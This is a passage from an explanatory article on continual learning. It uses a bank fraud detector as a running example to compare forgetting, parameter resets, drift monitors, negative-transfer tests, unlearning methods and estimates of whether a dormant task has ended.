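Li and colleagues compared their method, which followed up to six histories, with one that never forgets, one that tempers its posterior at a constant rate, and one that relearns from scratch after detecting a change. In the table, the figures for the first three datasets are average absolute errors multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The figures for the last two, which are image datasets, are percentages of correct answers.

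| Data | No forgetting | Constant forgetting | Full reset after a change | Tempering after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 13.27 | 11.71 | 12.74 | 11.61 |
| Gas sensors | 24.90 | 11.40 | 24.31 | 10.53 |
| Electricity prices | 16.59 | 13.37 | 12.49 | 7.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 88.7% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

Tempering after a detected change gave the lowest error on the first three datasets, where the relationship between inputs and answers changed. On malware, it was only slightly better than constant forgetting. On the images, constant forgetting did as well or slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the artificial shifts came at fairly regular intervals.

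The shifts rotated, moved and rescaled the images without changing their correct labels. Some forgetting still helped, so a change in inputs alone can justify forgetting when the learner only has to classify current images.

The method infers when to forget, but the user has to choose β, which sets how much it forgets. Tempering removes the same amount of information in every direction of weight space. A change in the checkout rule would therefore reduce the learner's confidence in what it knows about fake shops as much as its confidence in the old checkout rule. The learner could keep its old answers about fake shops, but new training could change them more easily.

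### Hard and soft resets

A network may need a reset even if its old knowledge is still useful. After long training on changing data, many networks suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in their ability to learn. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, cite earlier work that attributes this decline to shifts in the signals inside the network, which leave some units inactive, and to growing weights, which make training unstable.

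A hard reset returns weights to fresh initial values, either across the whole network or only in selected units. This restores plasticity but discards whatever those weights had learned. Galashov and colleagues propose a soft reset, which moves each weight only part of the way back. For a weight θ with initial value θ_0, the update is

θ̃ = γθ + (1 − γ)θ_0

α̃ = α(γ² + (1 − γ²)/r²)

θ_new = θ̃ − α̃ g(θ̃)

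Here α is the ordinary learning rate, g is the gradient of the error on the new batch, and r is a setting of at most 1. The drift parameter γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, this is ordinary training. If γ is 0, the weight first returns to its initial value, and then the update is applied.

For example, if γ is 0.9, a weight of 2 that started at 0.1 moves to 1.81. If r is also 0.5, the learning rate rises by 57%. After ten steps with the same γ, only 35% of the weight's original distance from its initial value would remain, ignoring changes from new training.

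The learner chooses γ from the data, without a separate alarm. It assumes that the best weights may have drifted since the last batch according to

θ_drifted ~ Normal(γθ + (1 − γ)θ_0, (1 − γ²)σ_0²)

where σ_0 measures the spread of the initial weights. Starting from γ = 1, it adjusts γ to increase the predictive likelihood, which is the probability of the new labels under this assumption. If the old weights already predict the new labels well, γ stays close to 1. If weights nearer the starting point would predict them better, γ falls.

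Galashov and colleagues tested the method on sequences of tasks that all used the same 10,000 images, from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. In some sequences, every task assigned new random labels, so it contradicted the previous one. In another, each task scrambled the pixels differently. The hard-reset learner restarted exactly when the task changed, while the soft-reset learner wasn't told when tasks changed. Soft resets still gave higher accuracy in every sequence. Their advantage was larger when tasks were so short that a fresh network reached only about 50% accuracy.

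The researchers also ran sequences of 200 tasks in which 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels were random. All the methods did about equally well on the shortest tasks, but soft resets outperformed plain training by more as tasks got longer. On two simulated robots, soft resets helped most when the learner made many updates for each new piece of experience. The robot comparison included a learner that reset all its weights every 200,000 steps.

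The simplest version takes about twice the computation of plain training. The most accurate version, which also tracks uncertainty in each weight, takes about 30 times as much. The results come from three random seeds and depend heavily on how fast γ is learned.

These image tests measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower a learner's score. Galashov and colleagues write that the method is "not designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting". In most versions, all the weights in a layer share one γ (biases have their own), so adapting to a new checkout rule could also pull back weights the fraud detector needs to recognize fake shops.

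### Resets on real streams

More recently, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested hard resets in *The Window Dilemma*. They gave a Hoeffding tree different monitors and restarted it after every alarm. The table shows its average accuracy on four of their 11 streams. The last column is for a tree that restarted on a fixed schedule, every 60 examples (32 for Luxembourg).

| Stream | No resets | DDM | ADWIN | D3, inputs only | Fixed schedule |
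|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, with sudden changes | 54.9% | 60.5% | 61.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Electricity prices | 80.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Rialto | 27.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 53.9% |
| Luxembourg | 90.2% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 90.2% | 64.0% |

On the insect stream, resets based on inputs alone lowered the tree's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. But another version of D3, which used a different classifier to compare the inputs, raised accuracy to 59.4%. Input-only alarms can therefore cause harmful forgetting, but they don't always.

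Better accuracy doesn't prove that the alarms were right either. On Rialto, restarting on a fixed schedule worked better than any of the monitors in the table. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that frequent alarms may help simply because they make a model retrain on recent data. They also point out that for most real streams, nobody knows when the changes happened, so there is usually no way to check whether an alarm was right.

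Choosing a better model often mattered more than detecting change. The researchers periodically retrained random forests, which combine many decision trees, either on all past data or only on the latest batch. The forest trained on all past data did better on eight of the 11 streams but worse on the insect stream, at 63.2% compared with 69.8%. Before adding a monitor, the bank should check whether the monitor can beat regular retraining on the bank's full history.

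### What an alarm can't identify

An alarm shows that some statistic changed, but the old answers may all still be right. Suppose a bank's customers start shopping abroad for the summer. An input monitor may raise an alarm because the payments look different, and an error monitor may raise one because the fraud detector makes more mistakes on unfamiliar payments. A hard reset would then erase correct knowledge about fake shops. The resulting losses wouldn't appear until the next sales, months later, when the bank might not connect them with the summer alarm.

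Oda tested a monitor that separates changes in inputs from changes in the rule linking inputs to labels. It trains two classifiers to tell old examples from recent ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the labels as well. If the labels make the two periods easier to tell apart, the rule has changed. If the old and recent inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that it can't compare them.

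In 40 runs on artificial streams, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and correctly identified the type of each change, with delays of 500 to 1,650 examples. Retraining after a rule change raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on one stream and from 60.4% to 86.2% on another. After a change in inputs alone, retraining used 2,000 labels but raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

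Once the bank knows that a rule has changed, it still has to find out which one. It could run a separate error monitor for each kind of payment. In the earlier example, DDM never detected the checkout change in the overall error rate. A DDM monitor with a history of 900 machine-speed checkouts would raise an alarm after about 99 more of them, or about 990 payments of all kinds. But more monitors would mean more false alarms, and each one needs current, labelled payments of its own kind, which a fake-shop monitor wouldn't have between sales.

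## Testing whether a particular old task helps or harms

The bank can find out whether an old task does harm by training its fraud detector with and without that task's data and comparing the results.

### Training two copies

Suppose the bank suspects that its old payments from machine-speed checkouts are making the detector worse. It trains two copies of one checkpoint, a saved set of the detector's weights, for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the usual mix of new and replayed payments. The other trains on the same mix, but with other payments replacing the old checkout payments. The bank then scores both copies on recent payments that neither has trained on and whose fraud reports are complete.

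Say the copy with the old checkout data gets 84% of 2,000 payments right, and the copy without them gets 86% of another 2,000 right. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 2,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0113

so the gap of two percentage points is about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. The result suggests that the old data do harm, but it doesn't settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual threshold of about two standard errors, the bank would need roughly 5,000 payments per copy.

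It can measure the gap more precisely without more payments by scoring both copies on the same 2,000. Then only the payments on which the copies disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on 200, and the copy without the old data is right on 120 of those and the other copy on 80, the gap is still two points, but it is now 40/√200, or about 2.8 standard errors.

Training also adds noise, because two copies trained on the same data in a different order end up slightly different. If this shifts each copy's accuracy by about one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points from training alone. Testing on more payments won't reduce that error, so the bank has to repeat both kinds of run several times and compare the averages.

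Both copies also start out knowing the old checkout rule, so the test measures the effect of continuing to rehearse it. A short test may miss much of the harm because the copy trained without the old data hasn't had time to forget the rule. Starting from a checkpoint that predates the task would avoid this, but takes more training.

### Which payments to test on

Whether the old data appears to help or harm can depend on which payments are used for testing. Suppose that 70% of payments come from personal accounts and 30% from business accounts, and that large transfers to new payees are a warning sign for personal accounts but routine for business accounts. Dropping the business data might raise accuracy on personal payments from 88% to 90% and cut accuracy on business payments from 90% to 75%. Overall accuracy would fall by about three points, but a test on personal payments alone would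 show only the improvement.

Research on transfer usually tests only the task that the learner is trying to improve. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, define the transfer gain from a second task as

TG = P_with − P_without

where P is performance on the target task. In terms of relevance, R = p (e_drop − e_keep) + s, this captures the effect s on the target and leaves out the value of the old task's own answers. The bank should use a representative sample of all recent payments, or weight the groups by what errors cost in each.

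### Trying a smaller weight first

A task that does harm at full weight may help at a lower weight. *ForkMerge* calls negative transfer weak if some smaller weight on the other task's data would make the transfer gain positive or zero, and strong if every weight above zero does harm.

The experiments used DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in 345 categories and six styles. With two styles weighted equally, 23 of the 30 pairings of a target with another style gave negative transfer. The ForkMerge method avoided it in all 30. It splits the model into two branches, trains one on the target alone and the other on both tasks, and after a fixed number of steps combines their weights:

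θ = (1 − λ) θ_alone + λ θ_joint

The method picks the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the best accuracy on held-out target data, then splits the combined model again and repeats. This amounts to running the with-and-without test throughout training.

The table shows accuracy on three of the styles when the learner could use all the others.

| Target style | Target alone | All styles, equal weights | ForkMerge |
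|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 77.6% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| Paintings | 71.8% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Quick drawings | 73.0% | 50.8% | 73.0% |

If the experimenters had tested only equal weights, they would have dropped the other styles when training on paintings and lost a gain of 1.7 points. For quick drawings, the other styles did not help at any weight. If old checkout data look harmful, the bank should therefore try them at a reduced weight, perhaps a third of the usual, before removing them. If the labels are wrong, reducing the data's weight is unlikely to work better than removing the data.

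### The cost of testing many tasks

Testing each of a detector's 40 old tasks takes 41 training runs, one with all the tasks and 40 that each leave out a different task. Doing each run five times brings the total to 205. Testing every combination of tasks is infeasible because there are about a trillion.

Testing tasks in groups takes fewer runs. If the bank sorts its 40 tasks into five groups of eight, it needs six runs to test the groups. If one group looks harmful, testing its members takes eight more runs, for a total of 14, or 70 if each run is done five times. But the effects of a helpful task and a harmful one in the same group can cancel out, so the bank should group tasks that it expects to have similar effects.

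Testing tasks one at a time can make overlapping tasks look useless even when the detector needs one of them. Suppose two old kinds of card counterfeiting taught the detector the same thing. Removing either would do no harm, because the other still teaches it, but removing both would lose the knowledge. The bank therefore needs a final run that leaves out all the tasks it plans to drop. It should also expect false positives. If none of the 40 tasks makes any difference, about two will still cross the threshold of two standard errors, and on average one of these will look harmful.

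*ForkMerge* has a version that trains a separate branch for each additional task, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of tasks. On DomainNet, average performance was 2.0% higher than training on the target task alone with two branches, 3.3% higher with four and 3.6% higher with six. Most of the benefit came from the first few branches, so the method can drop the least useful ones after the first merge.

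### Estimating transfer without a second training run

DEDUCE, a method from *Detect, Decide, Unlearn* (Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh, 2026), replaces the second training run with signs of negative transfer that take less computation to detect. When it finds them, it unlearns some old knowledge before learning the new data. DEDUCE is for streams where not all tasks are related. Earlier theory in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning* (Benavides-Prado and Riddle, 2022) gave less reason to unlearn because it assumed that all of a learner's tasks are related, in which case having more old tasks improves learning of new ones.

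One of its two checks starts from a theorem about domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data unlike those it learned from. For any model h,

E_T(h) ≤ E_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here E_S is the model's error on the old tasks, E_T is its error on the new one, d measures how much the inputs differ, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on both. The learner can measure E_S directly but must estimate d and λ.

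DEDUCE estimates d by training a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, much as the monitor D3 does. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate of ½d is |1 − 2e|, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right.

For λ, it uses the LEEP score (log expected empirical prediction), which measures how well the old model's answers predict the new labels:

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_s P(y_i | s) P(s | x_i)

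For each new input x_i, the old model assigns a probability P(s | x_i) to each old label s. P(y_i | s) comes from a table of how often each new label occurs with each old one. LEEP is 0 if each old label always occurs with the same new label and the model gives one old label probability 1 for every input. If there are two equally common new labels and the model's predictions carry no information about them, LEEP is log 0.5, about −0.69.

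Paper Notes' machine-written summary of *Detect, Decide, Unlearn* gives the resulting estimate as

bound = E_S + |1 − 2e| + c |LEEP|

where c is a scaling constant. If the actual error on the new task exceeds this bound, DEDUCE counts the transfer as negative. Suppose the detector's error on old payments is 0.08, the domain classifier's error rate is 0.40, LEEP is −0.30 and c is 0.5. The bound is 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.43, so an error of 50% on the new task would trigger unlearning and an error of 30% would not.

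The theorem behind this rule holds for every model, so if all three terms were exact, the error could never exceed the bound. An excess therefore mainly shows that an estimate is too low, most likely the LEEP term, which is only a proxy for λ.

For a contradicted task, that flaw happens to help. Suppose the right answers for machine-speed checkout have reversed completely while the payments look the same. The domain classifier does no better than chance, so it adds nothing to the bound. LEEP is close to 0 because "fraud" under the old rule now reliably means "legitimate". The bound is therefore only slightly above the old error of 0.08, while the actual error is above 0.9, which triggers the check. The true λ would be 1, since any model that gets the old answers right gets all the new ones wrong.

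The check can't be triggered when the new task looks nothing like the old ones, because a perfect domain classifier adds 1 to the bound and no error rate can exceed 1. Unrelated tasks can still interfere, as the quick drawings did.

### Comparing gradients

The bound requires a full pass over the new task's data. For streams that allow only one look at each example, DEDUCE compares gradients instead. It computes the gradient of the error on the replay buffer, g_old, and on the current batch, g_new, and detects a conflict if

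g_old · g_new ≤ ε |g_old| |g_new|

where ε is a tolerance between −1 and 0. With ε = 0, any angle of more than 90 degrees counts as a conflict. With ε = −0.5, the angle must be at least 120 degrees.

*ForkMerge* gives reason to doubt this signal. It updated a partly trained model by one step on two tasks together, then compared the transfer gain with the angle between the tasks' gradients. The two were not strongly correlated, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. An opposing gradient slows the model's progress on its training data, but it can also prevent overfitting, which improves the model's answers on new cases. A similar pattern appeared when an ordinary penalty on large weights replaced the second task.

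Gradient-based methods also did poorly in the full DomainNet comparison. Average accuracy over the six styles was 69.8% when each model trained only on its target and 63.0% when the tasks had equal weights. Two methods that weighted the other tasks by gradient similarity reached 62.3% and 59.7%, while ForkMerge reached 71.1%. *ForkMerge* found a better guide in whether adding the other task's data moved the training data closer to the target's test data or further from it. It measured this distance by how unsure a model trained on the mixture was about the test images. That would be a poor test for contradicted tasks, because a detector can be very sure of an outdated answer.

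These experiments trained on several tasks at the same time, so they don't rule out a closer relationship in a continual learner. But the product g_old · g_new is the same whether the old labels are out of date or the new ones are mistaken, and a conflict is just as likely to come from two rules that are both correct for different payments.

More recent work tends to combine gradients with other evidence. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) uses gradient geometry and the similarity of the tasks' loss distributions to determine when a new task should refine what the model learned from an earlier one.

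Both of DEDUCE's checks compare the new data with the old tasks as a whole, so neither tests an old task individually. To test the checkout task, a bank would have to compute the bound or the gradient from that task's stored examples alone. This still takes much less compute than training a second copy, so it could be a sensible way to choose which tasks to put through the full test.

### Unlearning and resetting

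After detecting negative transfer, DEDUCE takes an unlearning step before it trains on the current batch:

θ′ = θ + δ F⁻¹ [∇L_new − α ∇|θ − θ_k|²]

L_new is the error on the batch, δ is the unlearning rate, θ_k is the set of weights after the first k batches of the current task, and α sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards θ_k. (The Paper Notes summary prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would lower the error on the batch, but it describes a step that raises it.) F is the Fisher information, which EWC also uses to measure each weight's importance. Dividing by F makes the step largest for the weights that the old answers depend on least. If two weights have the same gradient but F is 4 for one and 0.25 for the other, the second moves 16 times as far.

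DEDUCE then trains on the batch in the usual way, with an EWC-style penalty.

Raising the error on the examples the learner is about to study is meant to move the less important weights away from values that suit the old tasks, so that they can learn something new. But F measures how important each weight is to the old answers, whether or not those answers are still right. If the detector relied heavily on a few weights for its old checkout rule, F would be large for those weights and DEDUCE would protect them.

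Separately, DEDUCE resets units in the network throughout training. Each unit's running score combines how strongly it affects the next layer with how important it has been to past answers. At each step, DEDUCE resets a small fraction of the units with the lowest scores and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A newly reset unit would have a score of zero, so DEDUCE exempts it from further resets for a set number of steps. The importance term is meant to protect units that are rarely active but matter when they are, such as one that responds only to fake shops.

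### What DEDUCE's results show

Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh added DEDUCE to nine continual learners, each with a replay buffer of 500 examples, and tested them on four image datasets. They report an average gain of up to 4.55% over existing methods. The table shows some of the results for the gradient version, as reported in Paper Notes. In the harder tests, the learner had to choose among all the classes it had seen so far, while in the easier ones it was given the task each image came from.

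| Learner | Dataset | Told the task? | Alone | With DEDUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | CIFAR-100 | No | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| HAL | CIFAR-100 | Yes | 45.1% | 72.8% |
| DER++ | CIFAR-100 | No | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| DER++ | Tiny-ImageNet | No | 15.6% | 22.1% |
| DER++ | Tiny-ImageNet | Yes | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| STAR | CORe50 | No | 36.8% | 42.2% |

Weak learners such as HAL gained the most. The gradient version generally did better than the bound, possibly because it can respond to every batch.

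The researchers also removed parts of the method from DER++ to see which of them mattered.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DER++ alone | 36.8% | 15.6% |
| With unlearning only | 39.4% | 16.6% |
| With unit resets only | 37.7% | 16.3% |
| Everything except the penalty protecting old weights | 39.6% | 19.6% |
| Full method | 39.8% | 22.1% |

On CIFAR-100, unlearning alone produced most of the gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, unlearning and resets each added a point or less when used alone, but the full method added 6.5 points. Removing the penalty meant to retain old knowledge reduced that gain by 2.5 points.

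A tolerance of ε = 0 worked best, and stricter settings, which trigger unlearning less often, did worse. Since ε can't go above 0, these results don't show what would happen if the learner unlearned before every batch. Testing that would show whether the detection helps or whether the unlearning step only adds useful noise.

All of these benchmarks test every old class to the end, so no old task becomes obsolete, and a learner that completely erased one would score lower. DEDUCE helped DER++ retain its old tasks, improving its backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on old tasks since the model learned them) by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. These results are good evidence that DEDUCE reduces interference between tasks that all still matter, but they don't show that it can recognize an obsolete task. Testing that would require a benchmark whose old tasks change,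 like the one Woźniak and Krawczyk describe.

### Thresholds for task similarity

Another approach is to measure how similar two tasks are and share knowledge only between similar ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called ETCL in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*. They prove a bound much like DEDUCE's, except that its last term is the average disagreement between the two tasks' correct answers on the same inputs, which would be large for the old and new checkout rules.

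ETCL's similarity test compares the main directions in which a network's internal signals vary on different tasks, rather than measuring this disagreement. It finds the new task's directions by feeding 5% of that task's training inputs through the current network and through an untrained copy. For each network, it measures the distance from these directions to the ones it stored for each old task, then divides each distance by the sum over all old tasks. An old task counts as similar if its share of the total distance is at least a threshold δ smaller in the current network than in the untrained copy.

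For example, suppose three old tasks each have a third of the total distance in the untrained network, and shares of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 in the trained one. With δ = 0.05, only the task at 0.20 counts as similar, because its share fell by more than δ. The share of the task at 0.30 fell by only about 0.03.

The shares add up to 1, so the old tasks can't all count as similar to the new one, even if they all are. With only one old task, the share is 1 in both networks, so that task never counts as similar. No single threshold works for every dataset, and ETCL sets it empirically for each one.

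ETCL uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the shape of each distribution. Replacing it with Euclidean distance cut accuracy from 82.6% to 72.7% on a sequence of 35 handwriting tasks, each from a different writer, and from 68.3% to 66.1% on a mixture of similar and dissimilar image tasks.

The test uses only inputs, so ETCL would probably classify old and new machine-speed checkouts as similar and reuse the old knowledge where it is wrong. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each task by a vector designed to reflect how well knowledge transfers. That is closer to what the bank wants to know than similarity alone.

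### Forgetting pretrained knowledge during fine-tuning

Researchers can use language models to test whether forgetting correct knowledge can help with something else. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on one of five question-answering tasks while making it forget one or more of the others.

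They didn't have the model's original training data, so they asked the model questions from the task it was to forget and used its own answers as a record of what it knew. To choose which answers to unlearn, they calculated a "forgetting confidence" for each answer x:

FC(x) = ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − α ∂L(x)/∂θ_i − θ*_i)²

The first two terms in the bracket give the weight after one training step on x from the base model. θ*_i is the weight after ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, and F_i is its importance to that task. A high score means that learning x would leave the model far from the weights that suit the new task. Fine-tuning included one high-scoring answer for every seven new examples and trained the model to make that answer less likely.

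This improved results on the new task in 18 of the 20 pairings. Forgetting dental questions raised accuracy on mathematics from 19.7% to about 21.8%, but forgetting science or psychology lowered accuracy on dental questions by more than 4%. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, results improved in 17 pairings, though mostly by smaller amounts.

Many of these gains are small enough to be noise, so their consistency across pairings is more convincing than any single result. If the mathematics test used the standard 1,319 questions, the two-point gain is only about 1.3 standard errors, calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples.

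The timing of the unlearning mattered at least as much as which tasks the model unlearned. The next table shows what happened when the model forgot all four other tasks. The changes are relative, so +10% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 44%.

| New task | Accuracy without forgetting | At regular intervals | At random times | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7% | +7.0% | −6.5% | −3.5% |
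| Elementary science | 43.0% | +5.5% | −10.1% | −73.9% |
| Sentiment | 49.6% | +2.1% | −0.5% | +2.3% |
| Dentistry | 36.9% | +1.5% | −4.9% | +0.8% |
| Psychology | 46.4% | +7.9% | +9.5% | −7.9% |

Unlearning everything first could ruin the model, apparently because it destroyed basic abilities that the new task also needed. Random timing did much worse than regular timing with the same ratio of learning to unlearning, which is harder to explain. Because the results depend so much on scheduling, the method is a risky way to judge which knowledge is harmful.

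Unlearning the answers with the highest scores gave better and steadier results than unlearning those with the lowest scores, which sometimes caused severe losses. But low-scoring answers weren't always worth keeping, and calculating the scores took about as much computation as an extra round of training on the candidate answers.

Nothing the model forgot was out of date. In about half of the pairings, it lost nearly all its accuracy on the forgotten task, and what it forgot included correct answers to school mathematics and science questions. That may be a good trade for a model that will only ever answer dental questions, but it would be a disaster for a bank that still needs the forgotten task.

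### Interference and obsolescence

A with-and-without test can thus show that old data do harm even when every old answer is still right. This can happen through interference, in which one live task harms another because they share weights. Separating the tasks remedies interference, while obsolescence requires forgetting or correcting the old task. The bank can tell interference from obsolescence with a further check on recent, correctly labelled cases of the old task.

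| Check | Two live tasks interfere | The old task is contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing the old data help the other task? | Yes | Possibly |
| Are the old answers right on recent cases of the old task? | Yes | No |
| Does a separate module for the old task solve the problem? | Yes | No, the module still gives wrong answers |
| What should the bank do? | Separate the tasks or enlarge the model | Replace the old labels and retrain |

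The rules about large transfers for personal and business accounts interfere with each other, but both are correct, so the bank could give each kind of account its own module on top of a shared network.

ETCL keeps tasks separate by assigning each one a small sub-network, chosen from the weights of one large network, and freezing those weights once the task is over. Later tasks can use the frozen weights but can't change them, apart from limited updates to the final layer for similar tasks. On the two sequences that mixed similar and dissimilar tasks, ETCL reached 78.8% and 68.3% accuracy, compared with 77.4% and 64.5% for a separate network per task. It handled conflicts between tasks without losing accuracy on the old ones in either sequence.

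The learner has to know which task it is facing, though, to use the right sub-network. A bank can easily see whether an account is personal or whether a checkout took place at machine speed, but it can't send each payment to the module for the right scam, because it doesn't yet know whether the payment is a scam. Freezing would also preserve the old checkout rule indefinitely.

If the recent cases show that the old answers are wrong, the bank still has to remove them without damaging anything else. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on documents that shared some facts and differed in others. The methods often removed the text but struggled to separate the shared facts from the unique ones, so they erased too much or too little. In a continual learner, removed knowledge can also come back. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) proposes separate measures for this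 return and for damage to other tasks, because the usual accuracy scores don't fully capture either.

For the checkout rule, the bank's safer option is to remove the payments with outdated labels from the replay buffer, train on newly labelled ones, and repeat the with-and-without test to confirm that the harm has gone. All of this requires recent cases of the old task, which don't exist if the task is dormant or finished.

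## Telling finished tasks from tasks that will return, and shelving or deleting them

When an old task has no recent cases to test, the bank has to estimate how likely it is to return, then compare the expected cost of relearning it with the cost of keeping it.

### Estimating the chance of return

The more often a task would appear if it were still active, the more strongly its absence suggests that it has ended. Suppose a scam came in short waves at random times, about 30 days apart on average, and a bank has now seen no sign of it for 90 days. Based on similar scams, and before taking the silence into account, the bank estimates a 10% chance that this one ended after its last appearance.

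A scam that is still alive stays away for 90 days with probability e^(−90/30), or about 5%, while one that has ended is certain to stay away. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this scam is still alive is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 31%

| Days since the last wave | Chance that the scam is still alive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 60 | 55% |
| 90 | 31% |
| 120 | 14% |
| 180 | 2% |

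Ecologists face the same problem when nobody has seen a species for years. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* describes a classical and a Bayesian approach. The classical test calculates the chance of such a long gap in sightings if the species survives. For the scam, the chance of such a long gap if it is still active is 5%. This is easily mistaken for the chance that the scam is still active, which is six times as high. *Are extinction opinions extinct?* uses the Bayesian formula, with an expert's opinion as the starting probability. Marketing researchers face a similar problem with shoppers who have stopped buying. *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions* (Fader and Hardie, 2005) works through the mathematics of a model that gives the chance that a customer with a given purchase history is still "alive".

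Suppose that relearning the scam would cost the bank $10,000 in missed fraud. There is a 31% chance that the scam is still active, in which case it will almost certainly return within a year, so forgetting it has an expected cost of about $3,100. If replaying its old examples for a year would cause $6,000 of errors on other payments, the bank should stop replaying them. If storing a copy of the old model costs $60 a year, the bank should store one.

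If the bank can review its decision on replay every month, the answer changes, and it should continue for now. A live scam has a 63% chance of returning in the next 30 days, so the overall chance is about 20%. Another month of replay would save about $2,000 on average and cost $500. By day 150, the expected saving for the next month has fallen to about $360, so the bank should stop.

### What can make the estimate wrong

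The 31% figure holds only if the bank knows the average gap. If it has seen only four gaps, averaging 30 days, the true average could easily be longer. If the bank also has no prior view of the rate, the chance of a 90-day silence from a live scam becomes (120/210)⁴, or about 11%, and the chance that the scam is alive rises to 49%. Regular timing would lower that chance. If waves had always come 28 to 32 days apart, 90 days without one would mean the scam was almost certainly over.

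The bank may also fail to notice a wave. If it detects only half of them, the chance that the scam is alive after 90 days is 67%. *Identifying species threatened with local extinction in tropical reef fisheries* accounts for the same problem in fish surveys by including survey effort and how easy a fish is to detect in its calculation. Criminals may also have stopped trying the scam because the bank's own fraud detector catches it, in which case they could start again if the detector forgets it.

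Another assumption is that the rate of appearances has stayed the same. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, note that most models assume a constant or declining rate, an assumption that may be hard to justify for an invasive species whose population is growing. A new scam spreading among criminals may likewise return sooner than its past gaps suggest.

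For a seasonal task, the bank should count missed seasons instead of quiet days. The fake-shop scam never appears between sales, so 90 quiet days in spring leave the chance that it is alive at 90%. If a live scam turns up in 95% of sales seasons, one season without it lowers the chance to 31%, the same drop that 90 quiet days caused for the random scam. A second missed season lowers it to about 2%.

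Knowing why a task would end can be stronger evidence that it has ended than a quiet period of any length. If the police arrest the group behind the random scam, the bank might raise its starting estimate that the scam has ended from 10% to 70%. The same 90 quiet days would then leave a 2% chance that the scam was still active. For cloned stripes, the bank knows from Mastercard's timetable when the task will be finished on that network's cards, even if the last swipes are still arriving the week before.

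### Recognizing a task that has returned

Researchers who study data streams call a task that comes back a recurring concept. The usual approach is to save copies of earlier models, which *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025) calls "cold copies", and reuse them when they become relevant again. In a method from *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019), when an alarm signals drift in the data, the learner saves its current classifier and searches the saved ones for a better match. To limit the damage from reusing the wrong model, it also trains a new classifier from scratch and, at the next alarm, keeps whichever of the reused and new classifiers was more accurate.

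Checking the store only after an alarm can miss a return. For instance, an old model may become the best one available while the current model is still doing well enough not to trigger an alarm. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts*, therefore score every stored model after each observation. Their method, SELeCT, keeps one classifier per concept, along with a summary of the data on which that classifier was active. It multiplies the likelihood of the recent data under each concept by a prior learned from past changes:

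prior of moving from i to j = N_ij / Σ_k N_ik

where N_ij is the number of times the stream has moved from concept i to concept j. Suppose fake shops followed the current scam in six of eight past changes and a phone scam followed it in the other two. The priors are 0.75 and 0.25. If the recent payments are twice as likely under the phone scam, fake shops are still the better guess, at 60%. SELeCT switches models only when another one has scored significantly higher over a stretch of recent data, so that noise doesn't make it jump back and forth.

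Halstead and colleagues tested SELeCT on streams in which every concept appeared three times. They scored it by κ, which is accuracy corrected for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The table compares SELeCT, 100 observations after each change, with a single decision tree that never adapts and a system that recognizes every concept perfectly.

| Data | Single tree | SELeCT | Perfect recognition |
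|---|---|---|---|
| Random decision trees | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Insects at different temperatures | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Speakers pronouncing different digits | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers from two age groups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

SELeCT captured most of the possible gain on the first two datasets. On the survey, even perfect recognition added only 0.03, so there was little reason to store anything.

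SELeCT received its labels immediately. A bank whose fraud reports take three weeks to become complete might not identify a four-week wave until it was nearly over. It could use the inputs instead, as *Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does for time series such as electricity use. The system describes each stored forecasting model by the mean and spread of the data it handles. For each new stretch of data, it uses the model with the closest description. If the new mean is more than three standard deviations from that model's, the system copies the model and trains only the copy on the new data, which leaves the other models unchanged.

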